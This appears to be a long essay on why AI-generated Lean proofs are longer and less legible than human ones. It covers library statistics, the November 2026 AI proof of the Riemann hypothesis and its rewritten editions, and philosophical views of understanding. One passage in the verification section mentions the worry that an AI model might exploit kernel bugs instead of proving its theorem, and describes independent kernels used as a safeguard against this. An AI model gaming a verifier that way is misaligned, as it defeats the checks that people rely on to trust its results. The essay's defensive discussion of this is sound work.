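Asher and Pellegrino studied four AI-generated Lean libraries other than OpenAI's and compared them with Mathlib and two smaller human-written ones, CSLib for computer science and PhysLib for physics. They left out projects aimed at a single theorem. For each library, they counted the claims that authors state inside proofs and how many times it uses each of its theorems and definitions. They also counted private declarations, which are theorems and definitions that the author has made unavailable to other files.

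| Library | Written by | Claims inside proofs, per theorem | Theorems with exactly one use | Text in declarations with exactly one use | Private declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 29% | 31% | 1% |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 37% | 36% | 4% |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 | 39% | 43% | 3% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 34% | 37% | 17% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 35% | 42% | 14% |
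| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 46% | 51% | 19% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 53% | 61% | 37% |

Proofs in all four AI libraries contain more stated claims than proofs in any of the human-written ones. In Atlas, nearly one theorem in five has at least five such claims in its proof, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in Mathlib. AI proofs are also longer, with medians of 22 to 49 tokens, compared with 10 to 17 for human proofs. They introduce 12 to 21 new facts per hundred tactic steps, while human proofs introduce 6 to 8.

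However, only some of the AI libraries reuse their results less than human libraries do. In Atlas and CSLib Frontier, at least half of the text is in declarations that are used only once, and most of those declarations form chains in which each lemma serves only the next. But FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti are within the human range on both measures of single use. Review may have helped Tau Ceti. According to its project page, AI systems review its code for coherence, reuse and compatibility with Mathlib, following rules that people wrote. But FormalFrontier scores about as well, so we can't attribute Tau Ceti's result to review alone.

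Private declarations separate the AI libraries from the human ones more cleanly. AI authors mark at least 14% of their declarations private, and human authors at most about 4%. Other files cannot use a private declaration, so it can shorten only the file it is in. AI authors also register fewer instances. An instance registers an object in Lean as a member of a general class, such as the groups in algebra, so that every theorem about the class applies to it automatically. Instances make up 0.8% to 3.2% of declarations in the AI libraries and 5.4% to 10.7% in the human ones. Registering instances is closer to what mathematicians mean by abstraction than the exact repetition that Aryal counts.

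Asher and Pellegrino also estimated how many bits each library's proofs take up after compression. The averages ranged from 305 to 561 bits per theorem in the human libraries and from 654 to 1,176 in the AI ones. An ordinary compressor removes a lot of repeated text, so the remaining difference supports the conclusion from Aryal's figures that exact repetition accounts for little of the extra length.

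One reason for caution is that they computed several dozen statistics and chose to discuss those that best illustrated the differences. They published the full list, and some of the others don't distinguish AI libraries from human ones. For example, the amount of sharing inside proof terms varies as much between areas of Mathlib as between the libraries.

### Could something other than AI explain the gap?

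Mathlib's proofs are edited both before and after they enter the library, so any comparison with them partly reflects that editing. *OPAL* (2026), a paper on maintaining Lean projects, reports that 41% of the recorded changes to Mathlib improve existing proofs rather than add new mathematics, for instance by shortening proofs or removing duplicates. Yet Barlark reports that review and maintenance shorten human proofs by only a few percent over several years. A lack of such maintenance therefore can't by itself explain why the proofs of OpenAI's main theorems are twenty times as long, unless it would shorten them far more than it shortens human proofs. Editing before a proof is accepted might have a larger effect.

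Aryal's human-written research code realizes far more compression than OpenAI's code, which is the best evidence that Mathlib's review doesn't fully explain the difference between human and AI proofs. But that evidence comes from only two efforts, which Aryal divided into 11 projects. Asher and Pellegrino's study can't separate the effect of review from that of authorship, because they call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI systems drafted some of it, and AI-generated if it gets little or no such review.

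The purpose of a proof matters too. Mathlib's contributors keep a separate archive of one-off proofs, which they write and review themselves. Asher and Pellegrino found 0.89 claims per theorem there, the same as in Tau Ceti and more than in FormalFrontier. So people who write for a single result can make as many claims per theorem as some AI proofs do. However, only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are private and 6.4% are instances, so purpose doesn't explain the differences in those rates. It also doesn't explain why Atlas has a much higher rate of claims.

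Subject matter could have a large effect, because some areas of Mathlib have 17 times as many claims per theorem as others. Comparing CSLib with CSLib Frontier roughly controls for this, since both cover computer science. The human-written CSLib has 0.31 claims per theorem and a median proof length of 12 tokens, compared with 1.61 and 34 for the AI-generated CSLib Frontier. The gap therefore remains when the subject is the same, although the two libraries also differ in size and aims.

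Software versions are a problem mainly for the smaller AI collections. Aryal had to compile every proof against the same version of Mathlib and chose the one OpenAI had used. With that version, 11% of the Putnam theorems, 20% of the sphere-packing theorems and 67% of the Olympiad theorems failed to compile. Long proofs failed more often, so the proofs that compiled probably make these collections look more concise than they are. The Olympiad figures rest on only 29 proofs, so they are weak evidence.

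Software updates can also make proofs look unusual for no mathematical reason. Aryal compared the mix of steps in different collections after removing names and other details specific to each theorem. Mathlib's contributors had recently replaced `omega` with a newer tactic that does the same job, while OpenAI's code still used the old one. Treating the two tactics as different would have increased the measured distance between OpenAI's code and Mathlib from 280 to 316 bits, so Aryal counted them as the same.

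Even so, the mix of steps in OpenAI's proofs was 5.8 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of the library. When Aryal replaced the output of each automated tactic with a single step, the ratio fell to 3.7. For human research code, it fell from 1.8 to 1.1, which is about what chance would produce. Automated tactics therefore don't fully explain why OpenAI's mix is unusual, though this comparison doesn't control for subject matter.

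However, a proof can be poorly compressed without having an unusual form, because an AI system can take the kinds of steps that people take and still organize them badly. Of all the AI collections, the sphere-packing proof has the mix of steps closest to human code, but it realizes only 14% of the available compression, the lowest share of any.

### Too long or too dense?

OpenAI's proofs contain many claims that are used only once, and they leave more repeated arguments unnamed. These two results hold up best under these checks, since Aryal found both in proofs without automation and in comparisons with human research code as well as Mathlib. The high rate of private declarations in other AI libraries also holds up well. These results support the view that AI-written formal proofs are too long and hard to reuse, although the factor of twenty for main theorems may partly reflect how difficult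 those theorems are.

Measuring Lean code is a poor way to find proofs that are too dense, because an author who skips the hard part in prose has to write it out for the kernel to check. Vocabulary that readers of Mathlib don't know could be one sign of density. Asher and Pellegrino measured how well a simple language model of Mathlib's code predicts the other libraries. The AI libraries took 7.9 to 9.4 bits per token, while the human-written PhysLib took 8.8 and CSLib 9.8. Unfamiliar vocabulary is therefore no more typical of AI authors than of people who write about physics or computer science.

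There is more evidence of density in proofs written in prose. Henry Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes a proof from OpenAI about games in which the players share quantum states. Yuen was disappointed by the write-up, which spends a long time on routine setup and then, deep in the paper, introduces the crucial idea "without any fuss or fanfare". That idea is a transformation that aligns the quantum states with each other. The proof gives readers too much detail about the setup and too little about the transformation, which is the combination Tao complained about. Naming repeated steps would shorten the setup but wouldn't explain the transformation.

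These studies also bear on Yu and Jia's suggestion that AI proofs resist compression. From about 100 steps up, OpenAI's proofs contain roughly as much exact repetition as Mathlib proofs of the same size, so in this respect they are no harder to compress. But removing all of it would cut their average length by only 10% to 20%. Some of what remains may be necessary, and some may belong to a roundabout argument that better names can't fix. To find out, someone has to take a long AI proof and look for a shorter proof of the same theorem.

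## What happened when the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was shortened and explained?

In November 2026, volunteers and a team at Anthropic tried to shorten the most famous AI proof so far, and several people tried to explain it in ordinary mathematical prose. The Anthropic team made it about 150 times shorter, so the first version was far longer than it needed to be. The team also published an edition for people to read, which is about four times as long as the shortest version.

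### The theorem

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which has a finite value when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and can be pictured as points on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the other zeros have a real part of 1/2, so they all lie on one vertical line.

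These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a smooth formula estimates that count to within about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is a million when the limit is a trillion. A zero to the right of the line would mean much larger errors somewhere. The AI proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and whose zeros determine how evenly primes are spread in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

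### The release and the checks

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it on November 20. It consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*. The four-page note released with the code doesn't contain the proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) explains that Alpöge had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous document that nobody could read.

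Other people began checking the code within hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that every file compiled, that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepted every file a second time. Sutherland also ran kernels written independently by other programmers. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another. This precaution became more important in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether a model might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked. Breitner's checker, which has a formal proof of correctness, accepted all 1.47 million declarations in just over three minutes on Sutherland's machine.

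On November 21 the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the result, which is Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis. People wrote that statement years earlier, so the code can't be proving a weaker theorem under the same name. The theorem is therefore true, even if De Toffoli and Duede would not call the code a proof.

The length of the code is much less informative. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge wrote in a note that there was no paper because it would run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later Alpöge called that figure a joke, and Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge wrote, "I went off the Lean to lengthmaxx", which could mean that Alpöge made the code long on purpose or only that the page count came from the code. But Alpöge also wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary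 in the end", so we can't treat 17 million lines as an estimate of what the theorem requires.

### Why deleting code barely helped

About two hundred volunteers began tidying the code. They merged files and removed declarations that seemed unused, and by November 26 they had cut the code by about a fifth, according to Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*. One group tried to automatically find and delete everything the main theorems didn't use. This could remove at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled, according to a Chinese news report by Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

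Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Pruned or Rewritten?*, calculated how much of the volunteers' version of November 25 could have been deleted. They started from the five main theorems and repeatedly followed every reference, which led to 826,654 of the 871,784 declarations. Deleting the rest would have removed only 2.8% of the lines that belong to declarations, and even that might not have been safe, because Lean sometimes needs a declaration to build a proof even though the finished proof term doesn't mention it.

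So the proof used almost all of the code, but a different proof might not need it. In the six-case proof that n³ − n is a multiple of 6, deleting any case breaks the proof, but all six become unnecessary once you notice that the expression is a product of three consecutive numbers. Finding savings like this requires replacing an argument instead of trimming it.

Much of the code was also background. Jay reports that the volunteers found the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code and the rest builds the tools for it, including established theories that Mathlib didn't contain. A paper would simply cite those theories. The same thing happened with Fermat's Last Theorem. The formal proof that Claude finished in September 2026 has more than 13 million lines, according to Fukui, while the two papers that first proved the theorem fill a single journal issue. The length of a formal proof therefore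 depends partly on what the library already contains.

But missing background can't explain most of this proof's length. If the 6.6% is a share of lines, the final argument alone took more than a million lines. The edition that Anthropic later wrote for readers has fewer than half a million, including all the background it needs beyond Mathlib.

### Two rewritten editions

On November 25 Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released two much shorter versions of the proof, written with colleagues and Claude. One has as little code as possible, and the other is for people to read. Both prove the same five theorems as the original. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact version passed all its checks the next day, including those by six different kernels.

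| Version | Files | Total lines | Non-blank lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, November 20 | 175,187 | 17.4 million | 15.5 million |
| Volunteers' version, November 25 | 47,885 | 14.6 million | 12.9 million |
| Readable edition | 801 | 478,000 | 433,000 |
| Compact edition | 792 | 113,000 | 95,000 |

Excluding comments, the readable edition has about 300,000 lines of code and the compact one about 76,000. Jay reports that Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while people gave direction and suggestions.

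Sernau described the method only briefly. According to Jay, Sernau expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications in it, and then folded it up again. In the original, steps that could have been combined were often in different files, and expanding the definitions put them side by side. This resembles eliminating a proof's cuts and then introducing better ones. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, for example to remove the material connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a question about number systems built from roots of unity.

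Takamatsu and colleagues compared the readable edition, as the Lean community had adopted it by November 26, with the volunteers' version. Only 47 of the readable edition's 26,018 declarations matched one in the volunteers' version, either in name and statement or by having the same long statement under another name. Nine of the 47 are the main theorems and the definitions they use, which had to stay the same. Of the 5,507 declarations in the volunteers' version that at least a hundred other files had used, only 17 survived. The comparison was of text, so it would miss a lemma that the team had kept but reworded. But the overall strategy survived, and the readable edition's notice describes the edition as a rewriting of Alpöge's proof.

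The new version was shorter because it needed far fewer intermediate results. It had 33 times fewer declarations, while their average length stayed the same, at about 13.5 lines. It didn't rely more heavily on Mathlib either, since the number of references to outside material per declaration barely changed, from 29.5 to 28.4.

Rewriting removed more than 97% of this proof, which is strong evidence against Yu and Jia's suggestion that AI proofs resist compression, at least in this case. It also shows that a measure of exact repetition can miss most of a proof's avoidable length, since naming every repeated argument would shorten OpenAI's proofs by about 10% on average. Other AI proofs may not shrink as much, because Alpöge doubted from the start that most of this code was necessary. Claude helped write both the original and the short versions, so the original's length doesn't show that AI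 systems can't find a shorter proof.

Nobody knows how much shorter the proof could get. Dehaye, a mathematician who has worked on the zeta function, found that volunteers made more than 2,000 changes to the readable edition after its release, but it still had about 480,000 lines on November 27. The number of declarations the main theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck and needs a bigger step. The compact edition shows that the proof can be shorter than 480,000 lines, though the volunteers may not have wanted an edition for readers to be that terse.

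### Why the readable edition is longer

According to Jay, the readable edition has many explanatory comments, a navigation guide, and a clearer structure than the compact edition. Takamatsu and colleagues found that it also separates general results from the argument for this theorem. None of the general results depend on that argument, so a reader can study them first or use them for something else. In the volunteers' version, the main divisions of the code all depend on one another.

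The readable edition is longer than the compact one mainly because it has about 224,000 more lines of code. It also has about 130,000 lines of comments, compared with about 20,000 in the compact edition, but this accounts for only about a third of the difference in length. Neither edition's makers have explained the extra code, but shorter code can hide more of the argument, as `omega` did in the small proof that a ≤ c + 1. If the compact edition uses such shortcuts throughout, its readers have to reconstruct many steps that the readable edition spells out.

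The people who made both editions evidently didn't think the shortest proof was the best one to read. By the earlier definition of legibility, they used more text to reduce the time a reader needs to reconstruct the argument. This is evidence only of their judgment and Claude's, because nobody has given the two editions to mathematicians and tested which they understand better. Takamatsu and colleagues quote the project's documentation on the new proof: "No mathematician has read it through".

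Even so, the rewriting made the code short enough for a team to divide up and read in full. At 1,000 lines an hour, one full-time reader would need more than eight years for the original, about 12 weeks for the readable edition and three weeks for the compact one. Nobody could follow advanced number theory at that speed, and the compact edition would presumably slow a reader down more. Jay also reports that the original took 21 hours to recompile on a powerful rented server, while the new version takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer.

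### Explaining the argument in prose

The first attempts to explain the proof came before it was rewritten. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, wrote a guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, posting a 164-page version on November 21 and a 265-page version the next day. It covers only the zeta function and deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes. The guide reduces this inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so it doesn't prove the inequality. Rubinstein calls the guide a work in progress and an aid to studying the proof.

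*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online atlas, divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to the code. It also summarizes the proof in three sentences. First, arithmetic limits how large certain sums over primes can get. Second, analysis shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would push the sums above this limit. Third, a symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros to the left. Number theorists know arguments like the last two well. The atlas locates the difficulty in the first stage, the same stage that Rubinstein's guide leaves unproved. A reader of either one could therefore learn why the theorem follows from the limit on the sums, but not why the limit holds.

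At the end of November, *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) presented a proof of roughly 700 pages that also covers the Dirichlet L-functions. The proof follows the arrangement of the readable edition, but it relies only on published mathematics and never refers to the Lean code. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models helped with the drafting, reasoning and checking.

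Liu's introduction makes it possible to see where the 1/2 in the theorem comes from. Let x be the size of the primes involved, and let R measure, on a suitable scale, how far a weighted sum over them exceeds its expected value. The argument builds a space with a very large number of dimensions, D, and chooses n vectors in it, where n is at most D but very close to it. It then estimates the volume these vectors span, once from above and once from below. Without one of the error terms, the two estimates together give

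$$D(A - 3L) \le n(A - mR + L)$$

Here A is a quantity that appears in both estimates, L is an error term, and m is the number of steps in a chain of constructions. Because n is at most D, we can replace nA + nL on the right with DA + DL if A + L isn't negative. The terms with A then cancel, leaving nmR ≤ 4DL. Since n is nearly D, R is at most about 4L/m.

The proof uses a chain of about √x steps, so once we undo the scaling, the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√x. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would make the excess larger than that for some large x, so no such zero exists. Fukui notes that Alpöge's four-page note also emphasizes the chain's length of √x. The hundreds of pages after Liu's introduction mainly establish the two estimates of the volume.

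The rewriting probably contributed to this progress, because Liu worked from the readable edition and follows its arrangement, while Rubinstein worked from the original and left thirteen gaps. But Rubinstein's second version came out only two days after the original proof, and Liu had at least a week longer and a good deal of other people's work to build on. As the code got shorter, the prose accounts grew from 164 pages to 265 and then about 700, because each covered more of the argument. Jay had guessed from the length of the compact edition that a written proof would take fewer than 1,300 pages. That estimate used Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for the original. With 60,000 pages it would have been about 310, so the number of lines was little help in predicting how much explanation the proof would need.

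On November 24, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formal proofs, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). By the end of the month, mathematicians had Liu's account of the strategy and a full argument in prose. According to Liu, the company AxiomMath and Liu independently released papers on November 29 that use the same strategy to extend the result to the zeta functions of two large families of number systems. But AI contributed to much of this work, so reuse of the method doesn't show that many people understand it.

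Dehaye says the shorter proof is "still not the proof I would find elegant", and points out that it relies at one point on a positive number whose value it never computes. Fukui, writing in November, thought mathematicians had yet to read and absorb the argument, and by early December they had had Liu's version for only about a week. Lean's checks don't cover that version, so a mistake in its 700 pages could mislead anyone trying to learn why the theorem is true, though the theorem would still be proved. Liu thanks a reader for having already found one mistake.

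## Does a shorter proof give more understanding?

Shortening a proof evidently doesn't always make it easier to understand, since the version of the Riemann proof that its makers wrote for readers isn't the shortest. Yet some philosophers hold that to understand something is to have a compressed description of it. Both can be right, because the description that has to be short is the one in the reader's head, and a longer text can make that description shorter. How much the reader understands also depends on which further questions they can answer with it.

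### Two proofs of one theorem

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, compares two proofs of a fact about square numbers. The number 5 is 2² + 1², and 13 is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, and in two ways: 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². In general, if two numbers are each a sum of two whole-number squares, so is their product. The first proof amounts to one line of school algebra:

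$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) = (ac-bd)^2 + (ad+bc)^2$$

Anyone can multiply out both sides and confirm that they are equal. But Avigad thinks this proof leaves the result mysterious, and the equality does look like a lucky accident.

The second proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Since −i also squares to −1, we can swap i and −i throughout any correct calculation and it stays correct. The swap turns a + bi into a − bi, which is called its conjugate. Applying the swap to a multiplication shows that the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates. The norm of a number is the number times its conjugate, which for a + bi is a² + b², so the norms are the sums of two squares. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, because both are the product of the two numbers and their conjugates. So the product of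 two sums of two squares is a norm, and hence a sum of two squares.

This proof is several times as long as the first if we count the theory, but it also explains why 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways. Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, so 65 = 4² + 7². Replacing the second factor with its conjugate leaves its norm unchanged but changes the product to 8 − i, so 65 = 8² + 1². The same argument with the square root of −2 in place of i shows that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. We could get both facts from the first proof by making the right substitutions, but nothing in it suggests trying them.

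### Compression in the reader's head

Applied to the text of these proofs, Chaitin's slogan "comprehension is compression" wrongly implies that the shorter one gives more understanding. Wilkenfeld (2019) defends a more careful version in *Understanding as Compression*. On this version, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. They also need some sense of which information is relevant, and what counts as useful depends on the context.

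Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who, to save time in an exam, memorized an entire proof that a system of logic is sound, meaning that its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step, the student would have lost the rest. An experienced logician may not remember a single sentence of the proof, but remembers that it works by induction on the length of a derivation and can rebuild the rest from the rules of the system.

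Therefore, only what the reader remembers has to be short. The Gaussian proof takes longer to read, but a reader who remembers only that "sums of two squares are norms, and norms multiply" can reconstruct the rest.

However, a reader who remembers the one-line identity can also rebuild its proof by multiplying out. If we care only about that proof, the identity is at least as good to remember as the Gaussian proof, which is better only when we also want to know such things as why 65 has two representations. Wilkenfeld accepts a similar result about fitting curves to data. If we want to understand only 22 data points, a complicated curve that fits them gives more understanding than a simple curve with a list of errors. The simple curve is better only for understanding how those points relate to the wider world.

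That concession seems reasonable, but it means compression is only part of this definition. Someone also has to decide which further questions matter, and that depends on the mathematics around the proof. Aryal's realized compression can't account for this, and neither can any other measure of a single proof's length.

Another objection is that some compression has nothing to do with understanding. If a proof contains a long run of similar symbols, a rule for reproducing them saves memory without making the proof clearer. Wilkenfeld agrees, but replies that people almost never store proofs that way, and that the definition is about what helps a person reconstruct information. So a computer's compressed copy of a Lean file wouldn't count as understanding.

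### Short for whom?

The geometer William Thurston thought that mathematicians should measure their success by whether people come to think more clearly about mathematics, and that correct proofs don't guarantee this. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove that four colors are enough for any map. Thurston argues in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the proof, and that people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

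Thurston also describes how the length of an explanation depends on the audience. Two specialists in the same subfield can often communicate the solution to a problem in minutes. A talk to members of the subfield takes an hour, and the paper is 15 or 20 pages long and takes perhaps days to read. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand them. Other parts were quick to explain to analysts and slow to explain to topologists. We should expect this if legibility is a code length relative to what a reader knows.

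Papers that are too compressed for their readers can damage a field. Early in his career, Thurston proved major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published them in a dense style that relied on background few people shared. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field. Thurston blamed this partly on the papers and partly on a system that rewards new theorems, since many thought he would prove all the important ones first. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, about 1,200 people received informal notes in which he tried to convey how he thought. Seminars around the world used the notes, though participants reported spending three weeks on the details of a single section.

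These are one mathematician's memories. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay they come from often forget that Thurston was defending work that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized as speculative. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating to what others need.

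Thurston's position is consistent with the two proofs about squares, since both can be correct while one gives more understanding. But it doesn't explain why that one gives more. It makes understanding a goal of mathematics, and someone who accepts that goal can still think people reach it through compression.

### Familiar parts and their purposes

*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) approaches the question from software. For a doctoral thesis in the 1980s, Letovsky analyzed transcripts of programmers thinking aloud while they maintained code, and built a system that looked for familiar patterns in a program and replaced each one with a call to a named library routine. Letovsky hoped the result would be shorter and easier to understand, because it consisted of parts that programmers already knew.

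Letovsky suggests judging proofs the same way, by their size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Authors can shorten a proof further by naming patterns that recur within it. This is also a compression theory, and it explains why number theorists find the Gaussian proof easy. They already know about norms, so for them it is about as short as the algebraic proof. But then size can't explain why they learn more from the Gaussian proof. Letovsky allows for this, noting that comprehensibility and insight may be different things.

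A reader can also recognize a part without knowing why it is there. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed in 1908 that most people who check every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, build on this by defining understanding a proof as reconstructing its plan. The plan is a tree with the theorem at the root, and each goal splits into smaller goals until a single inference is enough to reach each one. The reader has to work out how the author split each goal and reproduce the reasoning behind each split.

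One of their examples is a proof that n² + 3n is always even, which uses a short calculation for even n and another for odd n. A reader can verify the proof by checking the calculations, but understanding it also requires seeing why someone would try those two cases.

In the written-out algebraic proof about squares, the author subtracts 2abcd and then adds it back. A beginner will probably have no idea why. A more experienced reader sees that the two terms complete two squares and cancel each other. This reader can reconstruct the plan, and so understands the proof by Hamami and Morris's definition. Yet it may still seem lucky that the terms cancel. Hamami and Morris think understanding a proof is usually a precondition for understanding why the theorem is true, so they can accept that a reader might understand the proof but not why the theorem is true.

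Their definition can distinguish between two write-ups that use the same lemmas and have the same length, when only one tells the reader what each lemma is for. Yuen's complaint that OpenAI's write-up buried its crucial idea was about this kind of difference.

### A short axiom with a baffling proof

The hardest case for all these views may be a proof that a computer found in 2000. It concerns NAND, the logical operation that gives "false" when both its inputs are true and "true" otherwise. Wolfram (2025), in *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, writes NAND as a dot and considers this equation:

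$$((a\cdot b)\cdot c)\cdot(a\cdot((a\cdot c)\cdot a)) = c$$

Checking that NAND satisfies the equation is easy, since there are only eight combinations of true and false to try. The theorem is that the equation alone implies all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". One of those laws, a·b = b·a, is obvious for NAND, but it is far from obvious that every operation satisfying the equation must obey it.

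Whether the proof is short or long depends on what we measure:

| What we measure | Length |
|---|---|
| The axiom | One equation with six dots |
| The command that generates the proof | One line, given Wolfram's software |
| The proof of the whole theorem | 307 steps |
| The proof that a·b = b·a, with lemmas | 104 steps |
| The same proof without lemmas | 83,314 uses of the axiom |

Lemmas make the proof that a·b = b·a about 800 times shorter, but Wolfram reports that in a quarter of a century nobody had made much progress in understanding the full proof. Apart from a·b = b·a itself, the lemmas it uses most didn't seem to match anything in the mathematical literature.

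Wolfram tried to compress the proof further. Naming the most common expressions didn't help much. Wolfram then generated proofs of 1,341 small theorems from the same axiom and found 49 lemmas that appeared in every one. Taking these for granted cut the proof that a·b = b·a to 51 lemmas, but didn't seem to make it any easier to understand. Wolfram says people could name chunks of the proof and learn them by rote, but there would be little point unless the chunks were connected to concepts useful elsewhere.

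A crude reading of Chaitin's slogan would wrongly count this proof as understood, because a one-line command generates all of it. Wilkenfeld's definition does better, because nobody can rebuild the proof from a few remembered ideas. Wilkenfeld also says that someone who only knows which button starts the program doesn't understand much. Letovsky's suggestion also does fairly well, since the proof contains few parts that mathematicians would recognize. But Letovsky's other way to shorten a proof, naming its repeated parts, brought no insight here.

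Wolfram guesses that the theorem has no explanation beyond the fact that the steps work out. But the experiments looked for patterns mostly inside the proof and its close relatives, and Wolfram grants that understanding it may take an abstraction from outside. For example, mathematicians needed complex numbers to find the real solutions of some cubic equations, even though the imaginary parts cancel at the end. The Gaussian proof similarly explains a fact about whole numbers by going beyond the whole numbers. Someone who studied only the algebraic identity might never have thought of doing that, however thoroughly they compressed it.

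### Does a proof that nobody understands count?

Many philosophers and mathematicians hold that an ordinary proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. If so, Wolfram's 307 steps and the 17 million lines of the Riemann code count as proofs. De Toffoli and Duede want a different standard. They think a proof is special because it gives you a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since you can in principle check it yourself. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines, so we have to trust the software and the people who ran it.

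But mathematicians already trust each other a great deal, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. Thurston recalls learning as a student that people cited theorems without reading the proofs, and that some of these proofs had no written source. When he had doubts, though, someone could usually explain. By contrast, probably nobody could have explained the whole argument of the Riemann code on the day it came out.

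Their definition also implies that the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved on November 21, when the Lean organizations certified the code, and becomes proved only once people can follow the argument. This is awkward because the hypothesis could go from unproved to proved without anyone gaining stronger grounds for believing it. It seems clearer to say that the code proved the theorem and that understanding came, or will come, later.

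We can keep the ordinary meaning of "proof" and still accept most of what De Toffoli and Duede want. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2024) argues that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics. A correct proof may establish something trivial or unconnected to the rest of the subject, and some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally valuable. *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics* (Paulson, 2023) describes how Paulson's team formalized a large amount of advanced mathematics and wanted the results to be legible as well as correct. Paulson wrote that if automation ever found truly deep proofs, people would have to insist on an intelligible justification.

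In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) says he thinks theorems were always partly a stand-in for new concepts. He describes a theorem that was easy to state and prove once the right definitions were in place, but finding those definitions was the hard part. Other mathematicians later used them in a 700-page book, and one became a key ingredient in Bessis's solution of a classical problem. For centuries, solving a famous problem was good evidence that someone had found a new concept, so it made sense to reward people for theorems. Bessis argues that AI has broken this link, and expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible layer, such as Mathlib, and a layer of correct but incomprehensible results called "Mathslop".

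A correct proof can add to the body of mathematics even if it is unintelligible, although Bessis also claims that such proofs add nothing. Mathematicians can rely on a theorem once they know it is true, and Wolfram notes that they were assuming the Riemann hypothesis in other work before anyone had proved it. People can also use an unintelligible proof to develop a better one, as they did with the Riemann code. Bessis's claim is more plausible if it is about how much people can learn from such a proof as it stands.

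*The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, lists several purposes of proofs. We need a proof to know whether a statement is true, and a proof can also show why it is true. Even a failed attempt can lead to a new theorem, as happened with some of Fortnow's own results. Fortnow asks whether readers would be satisfied with a Lean proof of P ≠ NP that they couldn't understand. P ≠ NP means, roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Most experts already believe it, so they would probably be more interested in the proof's method than in the certainty it provides.

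### When elegance gets in the way

Mathematicians who value proofs that give understanding may neglect ugly routes to true results. Orzel (2026), in *Beauty Is a Trap?*, raises this worry after a lecture by the mathematician Nikhil Srivastava, who had contributed one of the ten questions in the February test of AI models. Srivastava accepted an AI answer as correct but was "repulsed" by it. Each step was valid, but Srivastava wondered why anyone would take many of them. Orzel asks whether a taste for elegance had delayed a solution. It can't have delayed this one for long, because Srivastava and some students already had an elegant proof.

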